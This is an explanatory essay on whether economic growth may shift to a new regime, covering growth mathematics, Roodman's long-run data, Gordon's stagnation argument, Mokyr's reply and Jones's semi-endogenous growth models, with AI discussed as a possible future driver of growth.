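# Will economic growth move to a new regime? What long-run growth models predict

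## What a growth regime is, and what the record shows so far

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that people produce. A growth regime is a long period in which the growth rate stays about the same or changes in a consistent pattern. The richest countries have long been in one such regime. In the United States, output per person has risen by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The world economy, which includes poorer countries that are catching up, has lately grown by a little over 3 percent a year.

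Over the longer record, though, growth has sped up greatly. Total output took more than a thousand years to double in the ancient world, while the latest doubling took about twenty years. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and says that hardly anyone foresaw either.

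These two records suggest different futures. Extending the last 150 years implies that rich countries will keep growing at about 2 percent a year, and that world growth will slow toward that rate as population growth fades and poor countries run out of things to copy. Roodman puts this conventional expectation at 2.5 percent a year or less for the whole world. Extending the last ten thousand years implies another acceleration. It is not obvious which period is the better guide, so forecasts differ. Robert Gordon expects a slowdown, Jones's models have growth fading as populations shrink, and Philippe Aghion thinks innovation can keep growth going. Roodman's equation, fitted to twelve thousand years of data, has output reaching infinity around 2047, which he takes as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021)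 examines whether AI could bring about "explosive growth", which he defines as world growth above 30 percent a year, by 2100.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that its producers add in a year. A bakery adds the price of its bread minus the price of the flour it bought, which avoids counting the flour twice. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world, adjusted for inflation. To combine figures across countries and centuries, statisticians convert them into international dollars. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) explains that one such dollar should buy the same goods in any country and any year. Growth in total output is roughly growth in output per person plus growth in population, which is one reason growth figures for the world differ from those for the average American.

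Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in outcome, and doubling times make this easier to see. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. For low rates, it is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.1 |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 |
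| 5% | 14 years | 132 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | about 13,800 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion |

A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, while a level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. The two can look alike for some years. An invention that eventually lifts output by 10 percent and takes ten years to spread adds about one percentage point a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of software, which accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Even if all software became free, the boost to output would be limited.

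### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units and grow at 2 percent a year today. When output reaches 200 units, the exponential economy still grows at 2 percent a year, while the hyperbolic one, whose growth rate is proportional to output, grows at 4 percent.

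| Years from now | Exponential economy | Hyperbolic economy | Growth rate of the hyperbolic economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 25 | 165 | 200 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 212 | 400 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 240 | 800 | 16% |
| 46.9 | 255 | 1,600 | 32% |
| 50 | 272 | no finite value | no finite value |

An observer might struggle to tell the two economies apart for the first 25 years. But each doubling in the hyperbolic economy takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Mathematicians call the end date a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must fail before that date.

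In general form, with y for output and c for a constant:

growth rate of y = c × y^B

The exponent B is the scale effect. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. In the hyperbolic case, the singularity lies 1 / (B × today's growth rate) years away. That is 50 years in the example, where B is 1 and growth starts at 0.02, and would be 100 years if B were 0.5. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of equation to two thousand years of world population data and predicted, evidently tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people for that year.

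### Twelve thousand years in one table

Roodman assembled the figures below for years up to 2000 from the work of historical demographers and the economist Angus Maddison. The GWP figure for 2025 is Roodman's 2019 total of $73.6 trillion plus six years of growth at the rates in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The 2025 population figure is the United Nations estimate.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person (1990 international $) | GWP (billions of the same $) | GWP growth per year since the previous date |
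|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.3% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2025 | 8,232 | about 10,600 | about 88,000 | 3.5% |

The early figures are rough. One population database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, and the $400 figure is an assumption about subsistence, not a measurement.

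Until 1820, economic growth came mostly from population growth. Population multiplied by 260 between the first date and 1820, while output per person less than doubled. Since then, population has multiplied by eight and output per person by fifteen.

The acceleration also seems to have stopped, at least for now. In Roodman's annual figures, GWP grew by about 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and about 3.4 percent a year from 1973 to 2019. Half a century is short on this table's scale, but long enough that the lack of further acceleration needs an explanation.

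World totals mix two kinds of growth. Catch-up growth comes from adopting methods that others already use, and it ends when a country has caught up, as it did in Japan. Frontier growth is the rise in output per person in the most productive countries, which have nobody to copy. Roodman uses France as a stand-in for the frontier because its records go back so far. French output per person, in 2011 dollars, was about $1,050 in the year 1, $1,750 in 1700 and $38,900 in 2019. The frontier has therefore already been through a regime change, since growth there was almost zero for seventeen centuries and then rose to a modern pace.

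That modern pace has been surprisingly steady. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, by Roodman's figures, and by about 2 percent since 1870, by Jones's. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by about nineteen over 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, and Jones points out that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. One interpretation is that no single technology, however important, changes the trend. Another, from Conversable Economist, is that it took all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent, in which case the trend may not continue without new ones.

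### Why riches stopped producing more people

For most of history, better harvests meant that more children survived, and the larger population consumed the extra food. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism, which explains why output per person in the table barely moves before 1820. As countries later grew rich, their birth rates fell. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. The leading explanation, for which Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each.

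Birth rates and population growth have fallen fast. Yearly births per 100 people worldwide fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to researchers at MIT. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to Roodman's companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and Statistics Times puts it at 0.83 percent for 2026. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they add that births have lately fallen most outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, so rising income cannot fully explain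 the decline.

### Capital, labour and ideas

Growth theory starts from a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. The standard one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one, often about 0.3. The term A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Economists work it out as a remainder. If capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, the two account for 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 percent growth; if output in fact grew by 3 percent, TFP grew by the other 1.4. Better technology raises A, and so does better organisation. So, unfortunately, do errors in measuring everything else.

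The exponents α and 1−α add up to one, which gives the function constant returns to scale in capital and labour. Two identical factories with identical workforces make twice as much as one. If α is 0.3, doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^0.3, a 23 percent increase, because the same workers now share twice as many machines.

Robert Solow used this to show in 1956 that capital alone cannot sustain growth. Hold A and L fixed, and suppose that people invest a constant share of output while a constant share of the capital stock wears out each year. As capital accumulates, wear grows in proportion to it, but output, and therefore investment, grows more slowly. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. A country that then doubles its investment rate will grow for a while and settle at an income about 35 percent higher (again with α at 0.3),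 which is a level effect. Lasting growth in output per person has to come from A. Solow's model does not explain growth in A; the economist assumes a rate. Roodman complains more generally that models of this family produce steady growth only when their builders assume it.

In 1990, Paul Romer asked what kind of thing A is. It consists largely of ideas, and an idea differs from a machine in that everyone can use it at once. Jones (2024) notes in a talk called *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a thousand workers need a thousand computers, but one new idea can make any number of people more productive. Economists call such a good nonrival. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

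Once ideas count as an input, production has increasing returns to scale. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Growth can then accelerate if more output supports more people and more people have more ideas, because each round of growth enlarges the inputs to the next. Davidson uses this loop to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Over the ten millennia of acceleration, rising output increased labour, capital and technology. After the demographic transition, rising output no longer increased labour, and growth at the frontier has been roughly constant since. On this account, future growth depends heavily on whether anything can replace labour as an input that grows with output. Davidson's candidate is AI that can do the work of people, since an economy can use its output to build more of it.

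### How hard the next idea is

Romer's argument leaves open how fast new ideas arrive. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

Research effort may mean the number of scientists or the money spent on them. The exponent λ, usually between zero and one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so at λ = 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles growth. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as technology advances.

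If A grows by 2 percent a year today and research effort never changes, A's growth rate will be 2 percent × 2^(−β) by the time A has doubled.

- With β below zero, past discoveries make further ones easier. At β = −1 the rate has risen to 4 percent, and A follows the hyperbolic path of the earlier example.
- With β at exactly zero, the rate is still 2 percent. Constant effort gives exponential growth indefinitely.
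- With β above zero, ideas get harder to find. At β = 1 the rate has dropped to 1 percent, and at β = 3 to a quarter of a percent.

An economy with a positive β can keep growing if research effort grows too. If effort rises by a steady percentage each year, A eventually grows at λ/β times that percentage. With λ at 1, β at 2 and effort rising by 4 percent a year, A grows by 2 percent a year. Growth can also accelerate if a richer economy puts more resources into research, because the increasing returns described above can then outweigh the growing difficulty. Growth in Roodman's model accelerates under plausible settings even though the model's returns to research fall. Long-run growth therefore depends a good deal on the size of β and on what drives research effort.

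### Left shoes and right shoes

Forecasts also depend on a second quantity, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If the price of one rises by 1 percent relative to the other, buyers reduce the amount they use of it relative to the other by σ percent. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. A factory that makes a million left shoes and ten right ones has made ten pairs, and making more left shoes will not increase that number. Two brands of the same nail have a σ close to infinity, since a builder can use either.

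Most inputs lie in between, and σ = 1 is an important boundary because below it the scarce input limits output however abundant the other becomes. Suppose two equally important inputs produce an output of 1 when there is one unit of each, and the first input is then multiplied by 100. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30. If σ is 1, as the production function above assumes for capital and labour, output rises to 10. If σ is 0.5, output rises to only 1.98, and even an infinite supply of the first input would not take it past 2. Tasks that improve slowly and limit output in this way are called weak links.

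Economists often use the same letter for different things, so the symbols in the original papers may not match those used here. In Jones's 2022 paper, also called *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, σ has a different meaning, the overall degree of increasing returns, according to 2025 slides on the paper. Jones's older work measures the difficulty of research by a parameter φ that equals 1 − β, so a β of 3.1 corresponds to a φ of −2.1, and "φ below one" means the same as "β above zero". Here A, B, β, λ and σ keep the meanings given above throughout.

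## Gordon's case that growth is slowing

US output per person has grown by an average of 2 percent a year since 1870, but Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks growth sped up and then slowed down over that period. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) argues that there was almost no growth before 1750, so the 250 years since then could be a one-off. Economists since Solow have mostly assumed that growth continues forever. Gordon follows output per person in the leading country, which was Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. It took 28 years to double from its 1929 level and 31 years to double from its 1957 level. In a scenario that he calls a fantasy, doubling from its 2007 level takes until about 2100.

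### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon sorts modern inventions into three industrial revolutions. The first, from about 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, which Gordon considers the most important, came between 1870 and 1900 and produced electric light, the internal combustion engine, piped water, the telephone and much of modern chemistry. The third began around 1960 and produced computers, the web and mobile phones.

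Gordon supports that ranking mostly with evidence from daily life. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Piped water ended that work and, along with sewers and better food handling, helped cut infant mortality from 22 percent in 1890 to under 1 percent after 1950.

Many of these improvements have a limit. Travel went from the speed of a horse to 550 miles an hour with the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly a little slower to save fuel. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban, which leaves little room for further urbanization. Central heating and air conditioning already keep rooms at 22 degrees Celsius all year, so there is little left to gain from better temperature control. In Gordon's account, follow-up inventions such as the interstate highways prolonged the gains until about 1970, when they dwindled.

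Computers also saved a lot of labour, but much of the saving came early. Telephone companies were producing bills from punch cards by 1960, and airlines had reservation systems in the 1970s. Between about 1995 and 2005, offices, libraries and car dealers moved from paper to screens, another change that can happen only once. Gordon argues that new devices since then have mostly served entertainment and communication. Food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

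Gordon likes to offer his audiences a choice. They can keep everything invented up to 2002, including running water and a laptop with access to Amazon, or they can have all the devices of the following decade but must carry water in and use an outhouse. Audiences laugh because the answer is obvious. The comparison is not quite fair, since it sets ten years of gadgets against pipes and sewers that cities took decades to build. The inventions people would least like to lose are also not necessarily those that add most to growth in a given year. For evidence on growth, Gordon relies on productivity figures.

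### The growth rates

Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, summarises the book he published that year and gives these rates for US output per hour of work:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% |
| 1994–2004 only | 2.26% |
| 1970–1994 and 2004–2015 combined | 1.38% |

Better education and more capital per hour of work contributed about the same amount in each of the first three periods, so TFP accounts for the difference. It grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it did before or after. These facts imply TFP growth of very roughly 1.8 percent a year in the middle period and 0.6 percent since.

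Gordon's figures fit with Jones's steady 2 percent because Jones measures output per person, while Gordon's table measures output per hour. Between 1965 and 1990 women entered paid work in large numbers, which raised hours worked per person and kept output per person growing faster than output per hour. Output per person still grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2007. Women's entry into paid work was another change that could happen only once, and hours per person are now falling because the baby boomers are retiring.

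The revival of 1994 to 2004 does not fit easily with a story of decline, so Gordon also explains why it ended. The magazine article *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016) goes through the economy sector by sector. Offices had networked computers and flat screens by 2005 and worked in much the same way ten years later. Large shops had already installed bar-code scanners and reorganised their supply chains. Cash machines and billion-share trading days date from the 1980s and 1990s. Young firms, which often bring in better methods, were also becoming scarcer. Firms no more than five years old had 19.2 percent of all jobs in 1982 and 10.7 percent in 2011.

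The revival was also small compared with the slowdown before it. If productivity had kept to its 1948–72 trend, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $83.20 of output in 2005 prices. On the slower 1972–96 trend, it would have produced $49.60. The actual figure was $53.90, so the internet boom made up about 13 percent of the gap between the two trends.

### The headwinds and the forecast

Gordon's forecasts also depend on what he calls headwinds, conditions that hold growth below the rate that innovation alone would allow. He subtracts their effects one at a time, starting from growth in output per person in the 2012 paper and from growth in output per hour in the 2016 book.

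| Percentage points per year | 2012 paper | 2016 book |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 1.8 | 1.38 |
| Education levels stop rising | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Ageing and retirement | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Growth in output per person** | **1.4** | **0.8** |
| Rising inequality | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Globalisation | −0.2 | – |
| Energy and environment | −0.2 | – |
| Debt, and the taxes or cuts to repay it | −0.3 | −0.1 |
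| **What is left** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

The last line of the 2012 column is growth in consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent of earners. The last line of the 2016 column is growth in the median person's disposable income from 2015 to 2040.

These bottom lines are less relevant to long-run growth, though they attracted much of the attention. Most of the subtractions below the middle line concern who receives the income or how much of it households can spend, and they would leave total output about the same. Gordon forecasts that output per person will grow 0.8 percent a year, compared with 2.11 percent from 1920 to 2014. At that rate, it would rise 22 percent over 25 years, compared with 69 percent at the earlier rate.

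That forecast is fairly sensitive to Gordon's decision to leave the decade 1994–2004 out of his starting rate, because he thinks nothing like it will recur. With that decade included, the starting rate would be about 1.6 percent and forecast growth in output per person would be a little over 1 percent. Anyone who expects AI to bring a similar decade will reject the exclusion, and their disagreement with Gordon will be about AI's effect on growth.

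Gordon does not claim much precision. He wrote in 2012 that "the particular numbers don't matter" and that he chose 0.2 percent for shock value because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700. He also limits the argument to the United States. Several of the headwinds are largely American, and he guesses that a Canadian or Swedish economist would be much less alarmed. He thinks more immigration could offset part of the population's ageing.

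### The other secular stagnation

Gordon's argument differs from the theory of "secular stagnation", though writers often give it that label. Alvin Hansen proposed secular stagnation at the end of the Great Depression, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it after the 2008 financial crisis. Their theory is about weak demand. If households want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates should fall until the two match. But interest rates cannot fall far below zero. If even a zero rate is too high, people spend too little to keep all workers and factories busy, and output stays below its potential.

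Gordon argues that potential output itself is growing more slowly, so growth would be slower even if everyone who wanted a job had one. The two theories call for different remedies. Government spending can put idle workers back to work, but it cannot repeat one-time improvements such as the introduction of indoor plumbing.

The 2012 paper sets aside the financial crisis and considers only the trend. To separate the two, Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, compares quarters with identical unemployment rates, which removes most of the effect of weak demand. Growth in total US output still fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–16. Slower productivity growth explains only half of the fall, and the rest must come from slower growth in hours worked.

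Weak investment plays a part in both theories. US firms have invested less, relative to their existing capital, in most years since 1987. Followers of Summers can treat this as a cause of weak demand. Gordon thinks it is largely a consequence of weaker innovation, since firms had plenty of cash but chose to buy back their own shares. The investment figures alone cannot show which view is right.

### Mokyr's reply: better tools for science

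Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, accepts much of Gordon's description of the headwinds but thinks technology will push growth up much more strongly than they hold it back. His objection concerns where inventions come from. Mokyr (2014), in *Secular Stagnation*, argues that technology supplies science with instruments, and that the resulting discoveries lead to new technology, often in an unrelated field. Evangelista Torricelli's barometer of 1643 showed that air has pressure. The barometer and the vacuum pump led to the first steam engines early in the eighteenth century. Better microscopes in the nineteenth century made the germ theory of disease possible. Today's researchers can simulate a new material on a computer before anyone makes it, and Mokyr thinks the indirect benefits of such tools may eventually exceed the direct ones.

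Mokyr returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025). Gordon's side holds that the easiest inventions have already been made. Mokyr answers that science keeps giving inventors better tools and expanding what there is to invent. He counts AI among the new tools, as a research assistant. He admits that he cannot be sure, and acknowledges evidence that research is becoming less productive. Gordon worries about debt and ageing, but Mokyr worries more about populism, nationalism and hostility to immigrants and experts, which could damage the institutions that innovation needs.

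Gordon replies to such optimists that his forecast includes continued innovation, since growth of 1.2 percent a year in output per hour is close to the US rate in 1970–94 and 2004–15. He also thinks people can foresee much of what is coming, and claims in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon 2014) that the future of technology can be forecast 50 or even 100 years ahead. This is hard to reconcile with his own 2012 list of famous misjudgements, which includes the 1943 remark that the world might need five computers.

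Gordon and Mokyr disagree partly about timing. More than half a century passed between the barometer and the steam engine, so Mokyr could be right about the long run and Gordon right about the years to 2040. For a while the data favoured Gordon. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, US output per hour grew by only about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, though the rate has since risen to 2.4 percent for reasons that economists dispute.

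### Growth that the statistics miss

Another objection, which Mokyr also makes, is that growth only appears to have slowed because the statistics miss some of it. Statisticians designed GDP for what he calls a "steel-and-wheat economy". A new app may be expensive to design but cost almost nothing to copy, so it can be worth a lot to its users while adding little to measured output.

Gordon agrees that GDP misses a great deal, but he argues that it missed more before 1970. The official figures left out most of the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant deaths. The consumer price index did not include cars until 1936, after they had improved enormously. Since then, statisticians have begun to adjust prices for the quality of cars and computers. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose figures Gordon cites, found that including the value of falling mortality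 triples the growth of US output per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50.

This objection can explain away the slowdown only if the statistics miss more growth now than they used to. Suppose they have always missed half a percentage point a year. True growth in output per hour was then 3.3 percent a year in 1920–70 and 2.1 percent afterwards. The country is richer than the statistics show, but growth still slowed by 1.2 points. To remove the slowdown, missed growth would have had to rise from 0.5 to 1.7 points a year.

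Philippe Aghion, Peter Klenow and three colleagues estimated one such error in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019). When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that its replacement's quality-adjusted price changed as much as the prices of products that survived. But a product that drives another off the market has usually improved by more than the survivors have, so the assumption overstates inflation and understates growth. The economists measured the error through market shares, since surviving businesses should steadily lose customers to newcomers if the newcomers are better. They found that US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, which adds up to 16 percent more output over the thirty years. The error did not grow much after 2005, however, so it cannot explain the sharp slowdown of those years.

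Their data begin in 1983, so they cannot show whether mismeasurement explains the earlier slowdown, around 1970. For that slowdown, the case against mismeasurement rests on Gordon's examples and work like Crafts's. The case seems fairly strong, since it is hard to think of free digital services that matter as much as the survival of one baby in five. Both findings still suggest that Gordon's forecast of 0.8 percent growth is too low for true living standards, which may rise half a percentage point faster than the official figures.

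### What the argument says about the next invention

Gordon has expected little from AI for at least a decade. His 2016 forecast already counts it, along with robots, 3-D printing and driverless vehicles, among the innovations that would deliver the 1.2 percent. In 2018 he described its effect as evolutionary, because machines were replacing workers slowly and in a minority of industries. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (March 2025), he said "It's not going to be a revolution" and called smartphones and apps minor compared with the change from horses to trucks. He doubted that AI could automate enough workplace tasks to matter much for the whole economy, but said he would be happy to be surprised. That interview appears to be his latest public statement on the subject, and it is old given how quickly AI changes.

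Frey (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. Like Gordon, he sees a single brief burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s. He expects AI to fall short of it because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided.

The same record also fits a more hopeful theory. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attributes the slowdown to a lull between waves of technology. On this theory, a major technology brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it is cheap and good enough. Growth fades when everyone has it and stays slow until the next one arrives, so AI could return productivity growth to about 2.3 percent a year, its average from 1947 to 2007. Gordon's history of three revolutions shows that the second was larger than the third, but it doesn't show that a fourth must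 be smaller still.

Gordon offers nothing like an idea production function to connect future inventions to research effort. Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson complained that his book never properly tied the pace of American innovation to the country's institutions. Gordon answered that the patent system and similar institutions had hardly changed over the period, and that the timing of electricity and the telephone reflected "a spontaneous response of inventors to technological opportunities", but he does not say what creates those opportunities. His ceilings on travel speed and room temperature are real, but they apply to needs that inventors have already met.

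Gordon therefore forecasts growth at the recent rate of 1.38 percent, less the headwinds. This is a reasonable default over 25 years, but it would have failed badly in 1870, at the start of the century he most admires. By his own account, growth had been slow for the previous hundred years, so his method would have predicted more slow growth.

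## Jones's case that growth fades when populations stop growing

Charles Jones explains what sets the pace of invention, which Gordon does not. In Jones's models people discover ideas, so growth depends on how many people are looking for them and how hard the next one is to find. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from deliberate research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which most economic policy does little to change. If the population stops growing, growth in output per person eventually fades.

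### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

The result follows from the idea production function, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), with R for research effort. If A grows at a constant rate, that product must stay constant, so R^λ and A^β have to grow at the same percentage rate. If R grows at rate n, R^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

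growth rate of A = λn / β

With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and research effort rising by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.3 percent a year. A one-time doubling of research effort speeds up growth temporarily, but growth then returns to its old rate, leaving technology about 25 percent higher than it would have been. More research funding therefore raises the level of technology, possibly by a lot, but not its long-run growth rate.

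Research effort can grow faster than the population while the share of people who work as researchers is rising. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run research effort grows at n, the growth rate of the population.

Jones doubts that better researchers can substitute for more researchers. If every researcher studies for 20 years and each year adds 5 percent to productivity, researchers become more productive by a fixed amount, and the gain does not repeat with each generation. For schooling to sustain growth, a child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that. Populations, by contrast, do grow in proportion to their size, because people have children.

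Jones's result overturned the leading models of the early 1990s, by Romer, by Aghion and Peter Howitt, and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. In those models, β was zero, so doubling the number of researchers permanently raised the growth rate. But as Alwyn Young noted in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, research effort in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose after the Second World War while growth stagnated or fell. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) makes a similar point over a longer period. US output per person grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994, a small difference given how much research had expanded.

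Young and others showed how β could still be zero. A larger economy makes more kinds of products, so its researchers may be spread over more projects. Total research then rises, but research per product and growth stay the same. National totals cannot rule this out, which is one reason Jones and three colleagues studied individual technologies.

### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research. Research productivity would stay constant if β were zero and researchers did not duplicate each other's work, but it fell sharply in every field they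 examined.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a steady 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. If β were zero, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold.

Estimates of β vary widely between fields. The last column below shows how much research effort must rise to keep growth steady while the technology doubles, assuming λ = 1.

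| Technology | β | Research effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US economy (TFP) | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn and soybean yields | about 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times |

Chips have the lowest β because their density doubled so often. If each doubling multiplies the required research effort by 1.15, twenty doublings multiply it by about 16, close to the increase Bloom and colleagues observed. Across the whole economy, research effort rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth was flat or falling. They also found β above zero for cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales and productivity of individual firms.

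If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the estimate of β for the economy drops to about 2. Long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/β, which is about a third in either case, so the choice of λ has little effect on the predicted growth rate.

### Disputes over the evidence

Most economists accept the basic pattern. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about the data despite intense debate. Economists disagree about what the data mean and, to some extent, about whether researchers have counted the right things.

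*Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) assembles a new census of trials and concludes that the apparent fall in the productivity of drug research comes from errors in measuring how much research took place. This weakens the evidence from medicine but does not affect the results for chips or crops.

A more basic criticism, from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), is that the estimate of β for the economy assumes λ is well above zero, meaning that more researchers produce faster progress at any given time. The US data do not show this. The number of researchers rose greatly but TFP growth did not, which could mean that ideas became harder to find or that the extra researchers contributed little. In the second case, β could be close to zero, and a shrinking research workforce would do little harm.

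λ is unlikely to be close to zero for chips, since firms hired those people to keep density rising. A value near zero is more plausible for the whole economy, because TFP also rises when managers reorganise a warehouse or workers find a quicker method, which nobody counts as research. But it would be odd if research mattered in every industry and not in the economy as a whole. The figure of 3.1 is therefore less certain than the finding that β is above zero.

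Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split the path from research to growth into two stages. Using 45 years of data on US firms, they found that patents per unit of research input have been rising. An earlier version of the paper also found little sign of a decline in high-quality patents. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their productivity faster, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patenting does not explain has declined.

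If so, the slowdown may have causes outside research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the remedy would then change too, because adding researchers works best when the problem is a shortage of ideas.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however, because one may cover a new class of drugs and another a small change to a hinge. The findings are also consistent with much of Jones's argument. If productivity growth is tied to growth in patenting, a firm that produces the same number of patents every year gets no lasting growth from them. Steady growth still requires ever more patents, and therefore more research, unless patents per unit of research keep rising fast enough.

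### Where past growth came from

If long-run growth is about a third of population growth, US growth of 2 percent a year seems far higher than population growth can explain. Jones argues that most of it came from changes that cannot continue forever. John Fernald and Jones estimated in 2014 that rising education and a rising share of people in research accounted for more than three quarters of US growth since 1950. A later, rougher calculation by Jones also allows for misallocation, the output an economy loses when people and capital are not where they would be most productive.

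| Source of growth in US output per person since the 1950s | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, and each year of it raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. It has since levelled off, with about 85 percent of young Americans finishing high school and a third finishing a four-year degree. Gordon includes this levelling off among the headwinds but subtracts only about 0.2 points for it. The figure for misallocation comes mostly from research on how falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the work they were best at.

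The split between population growth and a rising research share is assumed more than measured. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas, sets λ/β at a third and uses labour force growth of 1 percent a year. Population growth then explains 0.33 points, and the rising research share explains the rest. With λ/β at a half, each would explain 0.5 points.

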